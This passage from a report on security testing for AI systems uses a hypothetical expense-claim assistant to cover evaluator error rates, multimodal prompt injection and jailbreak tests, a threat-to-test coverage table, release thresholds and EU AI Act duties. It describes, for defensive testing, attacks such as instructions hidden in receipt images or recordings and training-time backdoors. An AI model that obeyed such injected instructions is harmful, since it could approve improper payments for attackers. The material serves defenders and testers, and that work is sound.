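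Wan and colleagues found a smaller reversal. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4 per cent against 1.9 per cent), while OpenAI Moderation made it look less vulnerable (3.5 per cent against 7.7 per cent). Human labels showed almost no difference between the two models. The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The OpenAI gap was, but statistical significance does not show that the evaluator was right.

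A fair comparison tests both systems with the same goals, the same number of attempts and the same rule for combining attempts. People should then label a sample of each system's answers and report the evaluator's mistakes separately for each system. If a second evaluator ranks the two systems the other way round, the buyer has no sound basis for preferring either until someone reads the answers on which the evaluators disagree.

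### Judging attacks that use pictures and sound

The error rates above come from text-only studies. Wan and colleagues left multimodal studies out of their review, and Erez and colleagues had their evaluators judge written prompts and answers. A tester who adds pictures or recordings can't assume the same evaluator will make the same mistakes.

An evaluator given only the typed request and the answer can miss what the attacker asked for. In a *FigStep* attack, for example, the forbidden subject appears only in the picture. In a joint-modal attack, the answer may be just "Yes, that will work", which looks harmless without the photograph. The tester can avoid this problem by giving the evaluator a written statement of the attacker's goal along with the answer.

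If the evaluator isn't given the picture, image attacks can seem less successful than they are. Suppose text and picture attacks each succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the evaluator wrongly counts 2 per cent of failures as successes. If it catches 90 per cent of the successful text attacks but only half of the successful picture attacks, it will report success rates of 10.8 per cent for text and 6.8 per cent for pictures. The tester might then put more effort into text attacks, even though both types need the same attention.

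Showing a language-model judge the hostile picture would expose it to the injection, so giving it a written goal instead is also safer. The assistant's answer may still repeat the injected instruction, so for payments the tester should rely on the payment record.

Evaluators of spoken answers often see only a transcript. If the assistant says "not approved" and the transcription software writes "now approved", the evaluator will record a success that never happened. A transcript can also leave out a second voice, or a long pause after which the assistant continues. People who check the evaluator should therefore listen to the recordings, because they would repeat its mistakes if they read the same transcript. Listening to 200 answers of 30 seconds each takes under two hours.

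Some evaluators also cut off long answers. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier processed only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. A spoken answer or a description of several pictures can run longer than that, and the harmful part may come at the end. The tester can check for this problem by placing content known to be harmful near the end of a long answer and seeing whether the evaluator counts it as a success.

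A model that can't read a picture or understand a recording may give an irrelevant answer, which an evaluator looking for refusals will count as a successful attack and one looking for harmful content will count as evidence of safety. The perception control shows which answers to set aside as untested, and the report should state how many there were for each modality.

### A checklist for reading somebody else's report

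- Find the definition of success. Two people should be able to apply it to the same answer and agree. For an agent, it should name something the agent changed or disclosed.
- Look for the evaluator's name and version, and for its prompt and cutoff if it has them. If it gives scores, ask how the rate changes when the cutoff moves by one step.
- Check how many answers people labelled, and whether those answers came from this system and these attacks. The report should count missed successes and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure hides the difference.
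- Convert the percentage back into counts. "4 per cent" could mean 2 successes in 50 attempts or 80 in 2,000, and it may count goals instead of attempts. Find out how many tries each goal received and whether one success was enough.
- Check that crashes, empty answers and pictures the model couldn't read were not counted as failed attacks.
- Ask what the evaluator received. If the attack used a picture or recording and the evaluator saw only text, look for a check by people who saw or heard the original.
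- For a rate of zero, divide 3 by the number of independent attempts, then divide the result by the share of successes the evaluator catches. If nobody measured that share, the zero has no reliable upper bound.
- For a comparison, check that both systems faced the same goals, attempts and evaluator, and that a second evaluator puts them in the same order.
- Request 20 answers that the evaluator counted as successes and 20 that it counted as failures, chosen at random, and read them. This takes less than an hour and can expose a badly chosen rule even if the report leaves out everything else. If the vendor can't supply any answers, a buyer should not rely on the rate.

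## Combining old and new tests in one test plan

Each kind of test described so far suits only part of the expense assistant. A robustness library can alter a receipt's pixels but doesn't check whether a payment followed, and a fuzzer can crash a file decoder without reaching the model. The company therefore needs a plan that matches each threat to tests that can detect it and sets out when to run them and which results would stop a release.

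### Which tests cover which threats

OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of its free online guide, the AI Exchange, divides tools into those for predictive AI (models that classify or score) and those for generative AI. The first group includes the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox, and the second includes PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo. This division is a useful start because the team can use it to choose ART for a fraud model and PyRIT for the chat box.

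The division works for components but less well for whole products. Testing with a photographed receipt requires both a gradient attack on the digits and a printed instruction, which come from different groups. The tool reviews also date from September 2024 and contain contradictions. They list all five generative tools as text-only, yet mark PyRIT as supporting speech recognition and garak as supporting object detection. None of the ten tools is marked for denial of service or data disclosure.

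The table below starts from threats instead. "Yes" means a well-run test of this kind can detect the weakness, and "partly" means it detects only some forms of it or needs extra work. The marks are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and individual tools may do better or worse.

| Threat | Accuracy tests | Robustness libraries | Red-teaming tools | Agent environments | Software security tests | Human testers |
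|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading of ordinary receipts | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Small pixel changes that alter an amount | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Typed jailbreak | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Instruction printed on a receipt or spoken in a recording | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm split between a picture and a recording | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
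| Instruction that appears only after resizing | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Old note that affects a later claim | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Payment tool that accepts forbidden requests | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Leak through a shared prompt cache | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Request that uses up time or money | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
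| Malformed file that takes over the server | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Copying the fraud model or identifying its training data | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Backdoor planted during training | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |

Two rows, pictures that change when resized and backdoors, have no "yes". For the pictures, the tester has to compare the text in each upload with the text in the picture the model receives. OWASP uses accuracy tests to detect a poisoned model, which works if the tampering changed the model's ordinary answers. Backdoors are harder to detect because a rare trigger probably won't appear in the test data, so the company also has to control where its models and training data come from.

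Some of the most useful tests bypass the model. OWASP recommends sending forged tool calls straight to the software that enforces permissions. For the expense assistant, the tester can use the assistant's own account to request approval of a 250-dollar claim, which the payment system should reject. If the 200-dollar limit exists only in the system prompt, nothing else stops an injection that gets past the model. The tester can also search the notes on earlier claims using each of two employees' credentials. If one employee's search returns the other's notes, the system has failed the test, even if the model would not have used them.

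Older tools can still help when the company's model is closed. OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester decides that an attacker is unlikely to steal the model, and a black-box search finds nothing harmful. But a database of horse photographs with ages is available, and the likely attackers include an expert with several days to spare. The tester therefore trains a substitute model and attacks it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Some of the altered pictures also fool the real model, one of them harmfully, so the model fails the test. The example is invented, but it gives a sensible rule, which is to stop testing after putting in as much effort as the attacker would.

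### Attempts to unite both kinds of test

Dreadnode, an AI security company, has built a framework meant to replace separate libraries. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses attacks, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. All three authors work for Dreadnode, so these are a company's claims about its own product. They call the framework the first unified approach to both kinds of system, which is doubtful because OWASP had already marked Armory, an open-source tool, as covering both evasion and direct prompt injection.

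The technical idea is sound, because attacks on both kinds of model repeatedly propose inputs and score them. But of the 46 attacks in the catalogue's four categories, only four target traditional models and only one combines modalities. None of those four uses gradients, so a company that has its model's weights would still need ART or Foolbox to run PGD, which does use gradients.

Dheekonda and colleagues tested the framework by running three jailbreak methods against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, using 68 goals about harmful content and bias. They attacked no classifier and sent no pictures or recordings, so the published test doesn't show that the framework works for both kinds of system.

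They report an attack success rate (ASR) of about 85 per cent, but their results table lists only 401 of the 674 attacks, or 59.5 per cent, as jailbreaks. It lists another 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. They don't explain the difference, but the 85 per cent figure probably includes 152 refused attacks. The framework recorded 573 "findings", which is 85 per cent of 674. Of these, 421 had medium or higher severity, exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The other 152 had low severity, so they were probably refusals that the judge scored at least 0.3 out of 1.

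The claim that the framework reduces weeks of work to hours also needs a comparison. The test took about three hours, but nobody timed a skilled tester doing the same work with existing tools. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and that no fixed catalogue is complete. The same model both wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

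Talluri's Auto-ART has the opposite gap. It includes modules for language models, but its published robustness results cover only classifiers. So there is little evidence yet that one framework can replace separate tools. The expense company would gain more by combining its test records than by combining its tools. Whichever tool runs a test, the company can record the threat tested, the system version, the number of attempts and the verdict in the same format.

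### A plan and budget for the expense assistant

The main test before a release uses 200 goals, each as typed text, a picture and a recording, with five runs of each:

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 200 goals × 3 modalities × 5 repeats | 3,000 |
| Verdicts | 3,000 runs × 2 evaluators | 6,000 |
| Runs that people check | 5 per cent of 3,000 | 150 |
| Clean claims | 200 goals × 3 modalities | 600 |
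| Look-alikes | 200 goals × 3 modalities | 600 |
| Perception controls | 200 goals × 2 modalities | 400 |

The typed and pictured versions go by e-mail, the highest-ranked route in the threat map. The recordings go through the phone app, the only route that accepts them, so their success rate isn't directly comparable with those of the other two versions. The chat box and the photographs taken in the app need their own smaller batches.

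The attacks and controls add up to 4,600 runs. If each run takes 35 seconds, including restoring the test environment, all of them take about 45 hours on one copy of the assistant or 11 hours on four. At the 0.35 cents assumed earlier for an ordinary invoice, using the model would cost about 16 dollars, although pictures and recordings may cost more.

The two evaluators should work differently so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. One is code that checks the payment record or looks for a planted string, and the other is a language-model judge.

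Human time is the scarcer resource, and a random 5 per cent sample doesn't use it well. Suppose both evaluators report success in 60 runs, only one does in another 60, and neither does in the remaining 2,880. A random sample of 150 would include about three runs from each of the first two groups. Reading all 120 runs that at least one evaluator flagged is better, but if they count towards the 150, only 30 checks are left for the other 2,880. Even if those 30 checks found no missed successes, up to about 9.5 per cent of the 2,880 runs, or some 270, could still contain one.

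The company should therefore use all 150 checks on runs that neither evaluator flagged, each with a different goal, and check the 120 flagged runs in addition. At two minutes a run, this takes nine hours instead of five. If the 150 contain no missed successes, the upper bound falls to about 2 per cent, or 57 runs. That is still nearly as many as the 60 that both evaluators found, so the report should give the bound as well as the measured rate.

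### What to run and when

Running the full test after every small change would be slow, so the company can divide the work:

| When | Tests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 60 saved attacks with five runs each, 50 clean claims with known totals, forged calls to the payment tool | Find out whether the change broke an existing protection |
| Before a release | The main test and its controls, gradient attacks if the weights are available, the cache-timing audit | Decide whether to release |
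| Every three months | A week with human testers, adaptive attacks, newly published attacks, fuzzing of the upload handler, the main test on the unchanged product | Look for new weaknesses and unannounced changes to the model |

The 350 runs in the first row take about 50 minutes on four copies of the assistant. Dependency checks should run every day, because researchers can discover a flaw in a component even if the company has changed nothing. Human testers should attack the finance team's review process as well as the assistant. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording or a long series of approval requests leads reviewers to approve something they would normally stop.

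Some changes need more than the first row but less than a complete retest:

| Change | What to test again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The main test with all controls, and gradient attacks computed for the new model | The new model may read small print better, follow instructions more reliably, or refuse differently |
| Image resizer | Picture attacks, perception controls, and a search for words that appear only after shrinking | The new resizer may reveal words that the old one hid |
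| New tool | Injection attacks on every route with the new tool as their target, and forged calls to it | An instruction that could do no harm before may now have an effect |
| New file type | The route map first, then hidden text, filters and the decoder | Existing filters may not check the new format, and its decoder may have flaws |

After the company replaces the resizer, the tester has to rebuild any pictures designed for the old one. The old pictures would probably all fail, which would make the assistant look safer even if the new resizer were just as easy to attack.

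A new evaluator also needs a check, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The tester can have the old and new evaluators judge the same saved answers.

### Why a fixed set of attacks loses value as evidence

A fixed set of attacks works well as a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The attacks stay the same, so if one starts succeeding after an update, the update is the likely cause. The tester should still repeat the attack a few times to rule out a single unlucky run.

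An attack set becomes weaker evidence of security each time developers use it to improve the system. Suppose 20 of 200 attacks succeed at first. The team adds filters and instructions until none of them does, then writes 200 new attacks in the same way and finds that 14 succeed. The attack success rate fell from 10 per cent to zero on the old set but is 7 per cent on comparable new attacks, so most of the apparent improvement came from fitting the defences to the old ones. If an attack set is public, the model's developer may also have trained the model to refuse the attacks in it. Neither of the team's sets includes attacks adapted to the new defences, which a real attacker could write.

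The expense company can keep 100 of its 200 goals fixed and write 100 new ones for each release. The developers don't see the new goals until the test is over, when the company adds any successful attacks to the saved set. If attacks succeed much more often on the new goals than on the fixed ones, that is a sign that the team has tuned the assistant to the fixed goals.

### Setting release thresholds

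Under OWASP's criteria, a test fails if the harm is too severe for the organisation to accept, given how likely somebody is to try the attack. Testers should assume that attackers know the published attacks, and shouldn't dismiss a serious outcome because it rarely occurred in testing.

This makes sense for payments because an attacker can reuse any file that works. If one hostile file in 100 always succeeds, a stranger who sends 20 different 200-dollar claims a day would collect 40 dollars a day on average, but 4,000 dollars a day after finding the file that works. A threshold based on the average success rate would miss this.

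One confirmed improper payment should therefore block the release until the company fixes the cause or adds a control outside the model. If it can't fix the model quickly, it can release the assistant and send all e-mailed claims to finance. For lesser harms, such as revealing the wording of the expenses policy, the company might accept an occasional successful attack. OWASP also allows an attack to succeed if an alert and a quick response limit the harm. The tester then has to check that finance receives the alert and stops the payment before the money leaves.

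The size of the test also limits how low a threshold can be. By the earlier calculation for a rate of zero, 100 new goals without a success can't support a threshold below about 3 per cent. A threshold of 1 per cent would take about 300 new goals, not more runs of the same 100.

It is also risky to require only that the new version has no higher success rate than the last one. Suppose 4 of the fixed goals succeeded before and 8 succeed now, including the original 4. All four changes are for the worse, but by the McNemar calculation used earlier, a split this uneven would happen by chance 12.5 per cent of the time. The tester can't conclude that the new version is generally weaker, but it may have four new ways to lose money. Somebody should examine all four before the release.

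The company also needs a limit on false alarms, or developers could meet every security threshold by blocking more claims. The company might require the assistant to handle at least 98 per cent of the look-alikes correctly.

### What the law and published guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Accuracy tests are therefore part of meeting a legal duty for these systems.

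*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes changes in a model's output that an attacker causes from those that arise naturally, for instance when real inputs differ from the training data. Article 15 of the Act makes a similar distinction. Tests with blurred receipts are relevant to its fourth paragraph, which covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. The fifth paragraph covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses, and mentions poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

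The fifth paragraph of Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but a supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice fits its general wording. An employee who jailbreaks the assistant is a less obvious case, because the employee is an authorised user. Article 15 sets no maximum ASR and prescribes no test method. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

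The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the start dates for these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some systems for managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Delayed technical standards were one stated reason for the changes. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so the company's record of changes could matter legally as well as technically.

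The expense assistant is probably not high-risk if it only checks receipts and pays claims. That could change if the company used it to evaluate employees' behaviour, for example by scoring their honesty. Annex III has exceptions, including one for preparatory tasks, but *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant chapter, shows that they don't apply to a listed system that profiles people. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

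OWASP's voluntary *AI Testing Guide* begins with threat modelling and then divides tests into four layers (application, model, infrastructure and data). According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 appeared in November 2025. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work. The four layers are a good check on the coverage table, particularly for teams that have tested only the model.

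NIST's guidance, which includes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary. In MEASURE 2.7 of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document a system's security and resilience. Dreadnode's framework automatically labels jailbreaks with MEASURE 2.7, and Dheekonda and colleagues call the result "compliance-ready evidence". The label shows which part of NIST's framework a result relates to, but not whether the company has tested enough.

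One set of records can support all of this work if it links each threat to its tests, results, thresholds and release decision. OWASP also advises testers to report untested threats as findings. For the expense assistant, these would include backdoors in a model bought from another company.
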